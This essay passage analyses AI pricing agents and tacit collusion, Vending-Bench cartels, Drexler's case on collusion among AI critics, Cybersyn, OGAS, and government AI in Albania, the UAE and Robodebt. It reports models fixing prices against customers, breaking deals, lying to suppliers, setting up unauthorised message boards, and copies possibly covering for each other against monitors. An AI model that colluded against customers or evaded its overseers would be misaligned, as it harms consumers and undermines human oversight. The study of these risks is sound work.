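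Agents that share a model will not necessarily trade alike, because they will have different instructions, data and clients, and some firms will tell theirs to buy when others panic. But the correlation between their trades on a calm day may not predict the correlation in a crisis, when every agent reads the same alarming news and has the same few seconds to respond. Regulators could measure this correlation from exchange records that identify each account, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used. To find out whether shared models caused it, they would also need to know which model was behind each account, which order books do not record.

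## Pricing agents that keep prices high together

The trading programs in the Flash Crash had no common aim. Programs that set prices for competing shops might acquire one, because every shop earns more if they all charge high prices. But each shop can earn more for a while by slightly undercutting the others, which normally keeps prices down. Pricing is therefore a good test of whether agents with different owners will cooperate at other people's expense without being told to.

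Sellers can collude tacitly, without communicating directly, if each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it cuts its price. Customers lose out just as they would from an explicit deal, but competition law is hard to apply because, as Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), it generally requires an agreement. Tacitly colluding sellers signal to one another through their prices. If one shop raises a price from $2.00 to $2.10 and its rival follows, anyone can see both prices but can't tell from them whether the shops are cooperating or have both had to pay their suppliers more.

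### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose *N* shops sell identical goods at the same high price and share a total profit of *π* equally in each round. A shop that charges a penny less wins every customer and takes nearly all of *π* for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost and keep them there, so nobody makes a profit afterwards.

Whether undercutting pays depends on *δ*, the weight a shop puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. It is less than 1 because money is worth more now than later, and because the market might not last. A shop that keeps cooperating earns *π*/*N* in every round, which is worth

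(*π*/*N*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*N* × (1 − *δ*))

A shop that undercuts earns *π* once and nothing more. Cooperating is at least as good if *π* / (*N* × (1 − *δ*)) ≥ *π*, which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

Two shops can keep prices high together only if *δ*, the value each puts on a unit of profit in the next period relative to one now, is at least 0.5. At 0.5, getting half the profit in every period is worth as much as getting all of it once. Ten shops need a *δ* of at least 0.9, and a hundred need at least 0.99.

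Cooperation gets harder with more sellers, but frequent price changes make it easier because the next round comes sooner. If an interest rate of 5 per cent a year is the only reason to discount the future, shops that change prices once a year have a *δ* of about 0.952, and up to 21 of them can cooperate under the formula. For shops that change prices daily, *δ* is about 0.99987 and the limit is nearly 7,500.

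It is hard to believe that 7,500 shops could hold a common price, so impatience can't be the main obstacle in a large market. The formula assumes that everyone notices a price cut at once. If a cut stays hidden for *k* rounds, the requirement becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*. With daily pricing, a 30-day delay lowers the limit to about 250 shops. The formula also doesn't explain how the shops arrive at a high price. Competitive pricing is stable too, since a shop gains nothing by being the only one to charge more.

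### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each price, given the prices in the previous round. The aircraft system ACAS X uses a similar table that its designers work out in advance, but a Q-learning seller fills in its own by trial and error. After charging price *a* in situation *s*, it updates the entry:

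new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The parameter *δ* makes the program count future profit, so it can learn that a price cut is followed by rounds of low profit.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues placed the sellers' average profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

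*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In a four-seller version of the market Lee uses, each seller makes 0.08 per round at competitive prices and 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price. An average profit of 0.17 would give a *Δ* of 0.75. Calvano's pairs of algorithms typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and groups of four averaged 0.56. The algorithms had learned a milder version of the punishment in the formula. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to the high price within a few rounds.

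Some economists doubt that all such results are collusion. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that a program may settle on a high price because it stopped experimenting too soon to learn what a lower one would earn. John Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it didn't charge. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and no shop could afford to lose money on experiments for that long.

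German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied its effect on their margins, the gap between the price at the pump and the cost of the fuel. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor, which counts against the explanation that the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better.

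Fast pricing software can raise prices without cooperation between sellers. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that all sellers' prices can rise when only some have faster pricing technology. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will match the cut before many customers notice. But this doesn't explain why margins at the German stations rose only when both had the software. Tacit collusion fits that pattern better, though the German study inferred which stations used the software and couldn't observe how it chose prices.

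### Language models setting prices

Language models don't need the long training that made Q-learning impractical. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that they can start work in a new market with only written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. The agents could not message each other. Each saw a history of recent prices and its own results, and wrote short plans and lessons for itself to read in the next round. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

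Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were noticeably higher with the first. A shopkeeper could write either sentence without intending collusion, so an investigator searching the instructions for evidence of intent might find none.

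The agents often wrote in their notes to themselves that they were concerned about starting a price war. The formula is based on the same reasoning, but this concern may not be why they chose high prices, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. A better test is to change the conditions in the formula and see whether prices change.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. They varied patience by telling agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. Two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, two impatient ones charged about the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged about 10 per cent more. Patience mattered in the way the theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues then increased the number of patient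 agents:

| Sellers | Lowest *δ* by the formula | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

Cooperation largely disappeared once there were five sellers. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price used as the baseline, which helps explain the high figure for three sellers. In Lee's market, the monopoly price would be about 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 per cent above it with four. Three agents still took longer than two to settle on a price.

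The increase also fell, from 22 to 7 per cent, when one of two agents had less access to data about its competitor's past prices. A seller has to see a price cut to punish it. Keppo and colleagues connect this result to the American government's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case targeted information sharing between competitors.

The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Lee ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four companies, keeping their reasoning to a minimum. All-Claude markets had an average *Δ* of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. All-GPT markets captured none of the extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where charging more reduces profit by driving away too many customers. A regulator who measured collusion only by profit would have missed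 these high prices.

Lee's figures also give a more realistic version of the repeated-game condition, because in this market an undercutter wins many customers but not all of them. A seller that drops its price to 1.50 while the other three hold the monopoly price of 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. If prices then fall to the competitive level for good, it earns 0.08 a round. Cooperation beats this price cut if

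0.20 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which requires a *δ* of about 0.54, well below the 0.75 that four sellers of identical goods would need.

The agents didn't enforce high prices as strictly as the formula assumes. Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and the other models followed a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. It therefore kept prices high for everyone while earning less than Claude or DeepSeek in the same markets. This is a problem for any law that fines the seller whose conduct raised the price, since other sellers may have profited more from the increase.

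*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that the way a firm deploys an agent also affects whether high prices last. An auditor therefore can't rule out collusion by examining only the model and its instructions.

### Vending machines that proposed a cartel

The agents in these experiments could not talk to each other. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. The model's score is its bank balance at the end. In the competitive version, called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Each starts with $500.

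In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had emailed its competitors to propose common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. named the competitors as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older version of Claude, and Claude World, a website about the model, said that all three had joined the cartel. Nobody had suggested one to Opus 4.6. The collusion was explicit and in plain English that anyone with access to the emails could have read.

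The models had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which makes the result harder to interpret. They may have treated the simulation as a game, and a person given that instruction in a board game might also propose a deal that would be illegal in a real shop. No real customers lost money. But a real owner might give an agent a similarly careless instruction, and the agent would have to recognise for itself that it must not fix prices.

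Later models have varied widely in how often they form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier versions, apparently because it was concerned about the consequences. Opus 4.8 also threatened price wars to hold other sellers to agreed prices, the punishment the theory relies on. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a separate set of internal simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

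The models that made agreements often broke them. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. In theory, they have a good reason to cheat near the end of the simulated year. On the last day, a seller has no future profit to lose by undercutting, so *δ* is effectively zero. A seller that expects this has less reason to cooperate the day before, and so on back to the start. Perfectly calculating sellers would therefore never form a cartel in a game with a known last day, but these models did.

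The newest results are more encouraging. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The other two models in that test, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either, but all three lied to suppliers. Anthropic's models have therefore moved both towards and away from collusion within a year. A model that turns down a cartel by email could still match its competitors' high prices, as the agents did in the experiments without messages.

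### A ban and a system of fines

The obvious remedy for agents that collude without being told to is to tell them not to. *Institutional AI* compares a written ban on collusion with rules that carry penalties. The experiment builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms run by language models decide how much of each of two goods to produce. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. They collude by dividing the market, with each firm largely giving up the good that the other makes more cheaply.

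In the 2024 set-up, the price of each good was 100 minus half its total quantity, and one firm paid 40 to make a unit while the other paid 50. If the firms compete over both goods, the price of each is about 63 and each firm earns roughly 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes only the good it can make for 40 and sells the quantity a monopolist would choose, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more.

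The 2026 experiment had three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their written instructions banned it. In the third, a program checked the firms' quantities and market shares for signs of collusion and applied a published list of penalties: a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. The firms received a notice of their status each round but still chose their own quantities.

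Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the ban and 5.6 per cent with penalties. Under the ban, collusion fell among firms running Grok-4 Fast but rose among those running GPT-5 Mini. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini agents did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, but their agents were setting prices, not quantities. A ban may work for one task and fail for another, so regulators can't assume that it has worked.

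Penalties deter collusion if

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding

where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its expected cost. With the figures above, a 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 would cost 630, enough to deter a firm that expected to pay it in at least 56 per cent of the rounds in which it colluded. At lower rates of detection, the fine would have to be higher.

The program had to enforce the rules in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. Its success may also partly reflect how the researchers measured collusion, because they used the same two features the program checked for, high market shares and specialisation. A firm might learn to make a little of both goods while still keeping total output low and prices high. Total profits did fall by 16 per cent, but the fines account for some of that. A real regulator would also have to work out what competitive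 behaviour looked like, which the experimenters could calculate because they had designed the market.

### Many different systems or many copies

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and that designers can readily prevent it. He considered highly capable systems that answer people's questions, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults in them. The usual objection is that the systems might cover for one another. Drexler replied that collusion is easiest when a few participants with similar histories and goals deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when it can survive a few defections. He argued that designers can avoid all of these conditions by using many different critics, giving each only the information it needs, and running each with no memory of earlier questions.

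The formula supports this argument, since a hundred independent participants need a *δ* of 0.99 to cooperate. Systems without memory can't punish anyone for what happened in an earlier round, so nothing deters members from breaking the cartel. Collusion is weaker still if a single informer can end it. If each of 100 critics has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a deception, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

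The main reply to Drexler is that 100 copies of one model are not 100 different parties. If the copies always reach the same verdict, the chance that they all stay silent is 95 per cent, the same as for a single critic.

The repeated-game condition changes in the same way. Suppose that when one seller undercuts, there is a probability *q* that all the others make the same cut at the same moment. It then gets only its usual share of that round's profit, and it takes the whole amount only if it acts alone. Its expected gain from undercutting is *q* × *π*/*N* + (1 − *q*) × *π*, and the condition for cooperation becomes

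*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*M*, where *M* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *N*

*M* is the effective number of sellers. With 100 sellers that decide independently, *q* is close to 0 and *M* is 100. If *q* is 0.9, *M* falls to 10.9 and the required *δ* falls to about 0.91. If *q* is 0.99, the 100 copies can cooperate about as easily as two independent sellers.

This calculation requires each copy to treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. A copy that took its rivals' prices as given would still expect to profit by undercutting them. Drexler anticipated a version of this problem, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and decide to collude. He answered that they would also infer that different systems exist, including critics with opposing roles, and would see that deception was too risky. That answer works only if the designers have included different systems,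 and a company that used one model for every role to save money would remove this reason for caution.

Lee's four copies of GPT never settled on a profitable price, so using identical models doesn't guarantee successful collusion. Using different companies' models doesn't reliably prevent it either. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Lee found that markets with one model from each of the four companies were significantly less collusive than single-model markets, but mixed markets as a whole were not. Keppo and colleagues found that a large and a small model together raised prices by 21 per cent, almost the same increase as with two identical models.

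Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupted cooperation, and prices stayed 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. The two kinds of program choose prices in very different ways, and Keppo and colleagues think neither could interpret the other's signals. Language models from rival companies have much more in common, including training text that contains textbook accounts of how sellers collude. To get the diversity that Drexler recommends, a designer would probably have to vary the systems' methods, information and goals as well as their suppliers.

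Drexler's other remedies suit a group of critics better than a market. Shops have to display their prices, and a pricing agent needs to remember past sales to do its job well. The pricing agents' owners had asked them to make money, and the agents did so by cooperating against customers, so the owners have little reason to break up the cartel. If agents colluded against their owners instead, the owners would have a strong incentive to bring in a different system to check on them. Copies that work for a single company, like the OpenAI agents that set up unauthorised message boards in 2026, don't have rival owners whose interests might keep them apart, so the company would have to introduce differences between them itself.

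## Running a national economy by computer: Chile's Cybersyn

In 1971, Chile's government began building a computer system, Project Cybersyn, to help it manage the industries it was taking over. Cybersyn never ran the economy, but its history bears on two of the conditions for a takeover: whether machines could run an economy, and whether anyone would have to carry out their decisions.

### Beer's design

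Salvador Allende, who won Chile's presidency in 1970, wanted to bring the main industries under state ownership without giving up democracy. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reports that workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and that fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list of planned takeovers. The government divided management posts equally among political parties, and some of the new managers were unqualified or corrupt.

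In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer helping to lead the nationalisation, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to managing companies. He arrived in Chile that November. His "viable system model" treated an organisation as a nervous system with five levels. The higher levels were meant to keep the whole stable while leaving the parts their independence. Medina describes how Beer explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist. When Beer reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people).

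The design had to fit the equipment Chile already had, because foreign currency was running short and imports were difficult. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that the national computer centre owned four mainframes and could offer Beer time on only one. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. Telex machines send typed text to one another over a communications network, so factories could report to the computer in Santiago without having computers themselves.

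Cybersyn had four parts: the telex network, software that checked the factories' figures, a simulator for trying out economic policies, and an operations room where officials would look at the results and decide what to do.

### How the software flagged a problem

Before a factory could join, an engineer had to visit it, chart its production process and find the bottlenecks. The engineer then chose a few figures to track, such as stocks of raw materials, output and the number of absent workers, and set a normal range for each. Every day a factory secretary would send the latest figures by telex, and staff in Santiago would check them and enter them into the computer.

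A figure outside its range might mean very little. The software used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new data arrive, to tell a passing anomaly from a lasting jump or the start of a trend. Suppose a cement works that usually makes about 100 tonnes a day reports 80. At first the program gives a probability of 0.8 to a one-day problem and 0.2 to a lasting fall. (These numbers are invented.) After a one-day problem, another low figure the next day would have a probability of only 0.05, but after a lasting fall it would have a probability of 0.9. If the next figure is low too, the probability of a lasting fall becomes

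(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82

The factory would get the alert first. If it didn't fix the problem within a set time, the alert would go to the next level of management, and eventually to the national government. Beer wanted these alerts to replace long printed reports based on monthly or yearly data, so that officials could concentrate on the industries that needed help.

### What worked and what was only planned

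The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of the software in London, and it produced its first results in mid-March 1972. The permanent version required engineers to study every nationalised firm, and they never finished. By May 1973, Cybersyn at least partly included about 27 per cent of the nationalised firms, and these firms brought in half the sector's revenue. But engineers may have fully modelled and connected only about twenty factories.

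The simulator remained experimental. The operations room was a prototype, which Allende visited at the end of 1972. It had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests that changed the pictures on the walls, though many of these were slides prepared beforehand. Photographs of the room made Cybersyn famous, but they make it look much more complete than it was. Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, describes the system as "never completely implemented".

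Cybersyn's most important use came in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government extended the telex network beyond the factories and used it to find out which roads were open, where its remaining trucks were, and which places were short of fuel or raw materials. The command centre had twenty telex machines, and Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. One official later said that it helped organise deliveries with only about 200 trucks.

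This success provides very little evidence about whether a computer could manage an economy, because people wrote and read the messages and the forecasting software played almost no part. The government could work out where a truck was needed, but even better software would not have enabled it to make a striking owner send one.

Flores and Beer drew different lessons. Flores still thought Cybersyn was useful, but he saw that it could do nothing about runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the danger of a coup. Beer wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption, and to have workers design the models of their own factories. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. They abandoned Cybersyn and destroyed the operations room, so nobody found out how the finished system would have performed.

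### OGAS

The Soviet Union had considered a far larger system. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, began work on OGAS, a national computer network that would collect economic data and help manage the planned economy. The design included a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals. Soviet leaders refused to fund the full network in 1970, and in 1971 the Communist Party congress endorsed only an expansion of local systems.

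The technology was an obstacle, since rival ministries had built computers with few common standards. But Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that OGAS failed mainly because of conflicts within the Soviet state. The finance ministry and the central statistical office fought over who would control the network, and many officials and factory managers relied on informal deals that the network might have exposed. People who control an economy can refuse to hand over that control, even in a country committed to planning.

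### What planning computes

Industries in every economy use one another's products, and OGAS would have needed to solve the problem this creates. The economist Wassily Leontief set out these dependencies in input-output tables, which record how much of each good it takes to make a unit of every other good.

Take an economy with two goods, coal (good 1) and steel (good 2). Each unit of coal uses 0.2 units of coal and 0.4 of steel. Each unit of steel uses 0.3 of coal and 0.1 of steel. The planners want 50 units of coal and 20 of steel left over for final demand, meaning everything that the two industries don't use up themselves. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the total outputs, then

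*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 50

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 20

Moving the industries' own use to the left gives

0.8*x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂ = 50

−0.4*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ = 20

Doubling the second equation gives −0.8*x*₁ + 1.8*x*₂ = 40. Adding this to the first equation cancels the coal terms and leaves 1.5*x*₂ = 90, so *x*₂ = 60. The first equation then becomes 0.8*x*₁ = 50 + 18 = 68, so *x*₁ = 85.

The economy therefore has to produce 85 units of coal and 60 of steel. Mining uses 17 units of the coal and steelmaking uses 18, which leaves 50. Mining also uses 34 units of the steel and steelmaking uses 6, which leaves 20.

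A computer can also reach the answer in rounds. Making 50 units of coal and 20 of steel uses up 16 of coal and 22 of steel, so the plan rises to 66 and 42. Making those extra inputs uses up a further 9.8 of coal and 8.6 of steel, which the computer adds to the plan before repeating the step. The remaining error roughly halves each round, and after ten rounds both totals are within 0.04 of the right answer.

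This method scales well because most goods use only a small fraction of all the others. With ten million goods that each need 100 inputs, a round takes a billion multiplications, and a good laptop could do thirty rounds in minutes. Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle, although a real plan would be harder because it would also have to choose between ways of making the same thing and schedule deliveries over time.

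The results are only as accurate as the numbers in the table. Suppose the manager of the steelworks reports that a unit of steel needs 0.4 units of coal instead of 0.3, to be sure of never running out. The equations now give outputs of about 94.6 units of coal and 64.3 units of steel. Both industries produce more, but final demand gets no more than before, and 6.4 units of coal pile up at the steelworks. The computer solves the equations correctly but can't detect the manager's lie from them.

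Someone has to choose the 50 and the 20, the amounts of coal and steel people should have, because the equations don't determine them. Whoever chooses them has more control over the economy than the machine that calculates the rest.

### Lange and Hayek

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could imitate a market by raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. In his essay *The Computer and the Market*, published posthumously in 1967, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second, which made the market look like a calculating device from before the electronic age. He expected computers to be most useful for planning long-term investment, which he thought markets did badly, but he did not think they could handle every economic problem.

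Friedrich Hayek had answered the earlier proposal in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as a ship about to sail half-empty. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even though most of them don't know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

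In a 1968 lecture, Hayek went further and described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Before a new product goes on sale, for example, nobody can collect the number of people who will buy it at a given price, because nobody knows it. Even the customers may not know whether they will buy the product until they see it and its rivals.

More computing power answers the objection that nobody could solve so many equations. It also partly answers the objection about scattered knowledge, because phones, sensors and payment records now capture many of the circumstances Hayek had in mind. A shipping company's software may record that a vessel is half-empty before its captain knows.

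Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig extend this argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI can turn knowledge that once existed only in workers' heads into something an organisation can own and transfer, and can let a central office process more information. Both changes would make centralised decisions more attractive than they were in Hayek's time. For example, an AI system that learned from thousands of recorded repairs might give head office much of what only an experienced mechanic used to know.

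Their argument doesn't remove the steelworks manager's reason to lie. AI could catch some false reports by comparing them with deliveries and electricity use, but managers could also use AI to make false reports more convincing. The argument also doesn't fully answer Hayek's point about discovery, because an input-output table has no row for a good that nobody has invented. A planner could still run experiments, as online shops do when they show different prices to different customers. But the planner would learn from them only if people could refuse to buy and some people with unpopular ideas could get the resources to try them. A planned economy with those features would have brought back much of the market.

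Large companies already plan internally on a scale that would have impressed Lange, which suggests that planning can work on a larger scale than its critics once thought. But these companies buy and sell at prices set outside the company, which help them notice when a plan is wasteful. A planner in charge of the whole economy would lose that check unless it could use other countries' prices.

### The levers of a modern economy

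A machine that could calculate a good plan would still need authority to put it into effect. In most countries, several institutions hold that authority between them:

| Lever | Who decides | What software commonly does already |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Central banks, commercial banks and card companies, under rules made by law | Approves or blocks most ordinary payments |
| Budget | Parliament votes on it and the finance ministry administers it | Calculates taxes and routine benefits |
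| Interest rates | Usually a committee at the central bank | Produces forecasts for the committee |
| Public procurement | Ministries, agencies and local councils | Publishes tenders and collects bids |
| Energy | Energy companies, grid operators and regulators | Sets the output of many power stations |

Electricity comes closest to Lange's idea. In much of the United States, power station owners tell the grid operator how much they can produce and at what price. A computer finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line, and sends each station a new target about every five minutes. Suppose demand is 500 megawatts, and two stations can each supply 300, one at $20 per megawatt-hour and the other at $35. The computer will assign 300 to the cheaper station and 200 to the other. If the line from the cheaper station can carry only 250, the computer will assign 250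 to each.

This is central planning by a machine with real authority, and it works. But the task is unusually simple because the stations all produce the same thing, which everyone can measure. The computer also bases its prices on the stations' own offers, so Hayek could cite electricity in support of his argument too. People can take over from the software, but running the system by hand for long would be difficult and probably more expensive.

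Some levers would also give people more time than others to correct a mistake. A change in interest rates usually takes a year or more to have its full effect, so a committee that followed bad advice could often reverse its decision before most of the damage occurred. But a blocked payment or a wrong instruction to a power station takes effect at once.

Dividing control of economic policy among institutions makes a takeover harder, because an AI system that gained influence over the finance ministry would still not control interest rates. That protection would weaken if all the institutions took advice from the same AI system. Asimov's fictional Machines ran a planet by giving advice, without direct control of any of these policies.

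### Albania's AI "minister"

Public procurement is the economic function that a government has most publicly promised to an AI system. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced a virtual minister called Diella. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) reports his promise that the AI would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free". Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes government figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal in roughly its first eight months.

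The legal documents fell short of the promise. The German broadcaster DW found that the list of ministers approved by the president did not include Diella. The appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the president's decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court found Diella to be an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. The court said that a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, so responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gives that power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi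 i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human oversight of such systems and a way to suspend them if someone may have tampered with their data.

The court did not examine the merits of the opposition's complaint because it decided that the decrees set no general rules and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a question of image. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court held that the rules on who may be a minister, including those on incompatible roles, don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person.

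Diella doesn't seem to have taken over procurement in practice. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted early on that the government would not leave the job to Diella alone. According to an official announcement, the economy minister hoped to introduce AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement with Diella. He also said that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

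Manual checks would be a real safeguard, because a losing bidder has a reason to look for mistakes and the expertise to find them. They are especially important because, although an AI system can't take a bribe, the people who choose its data and write its instructions can. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by a network of investigative journalists that the agency behind Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders.

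### The United Arab Emirates and Robodebt

The United Arab Emirates has much broader plans. In April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of the government's sectors and services would use agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, adds that the government would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted agentic AI. This gives ministers a personal reason to approve a system even if they have doubts about it.

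The Cabinet then chose the first services to move, in four groups that cover citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations* describes teams led by the minister or head of each organisation, and a programme to train 80,000 employees. In September, the Cabinet introduced an AI system for its own work. Its 32 assistants analyse policies and draft laws, compare them with past decisions, track the results of ministers' decisions and make recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The system legally only advises ministers, who still make the decisions, but their control in practice will depend on whether they notice bad advice, as with the FAA's SMART system.

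By November the wording of the main target had softened. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations. Support could mean anything from drafting a letter to deciding a case. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company, said that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He thought questions of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

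The percentage of services a government automates is a poor measure of how much authority it has handed over. It could automate half of its procedures, such as licence renewals and changes of address, and still leave every important economic decision to people. It could also hand over a lot of authority by automating very few procedures, if one of them was the approval of large payments. The UAE's plans include a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents, with a single gateway for access. The gateway should make it easier to cut off a faulty agent, but it would also be a single point of failure for services that people come to rely on. The first of these is Mira, an agent through which the public will be able to use government services from March 2027.

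An older Australian scheme shows that a simple program can have more power over people than a virtual minister. Under Robodebt, which began on a large scale in 2016, a computer compared people's benefit records with the tax office's records of their yearly income. It spread the income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch as a possible overpayment. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no work. The government had removed most of the manual checks that might have caught this, and left people to prove that they didn't owe the money.

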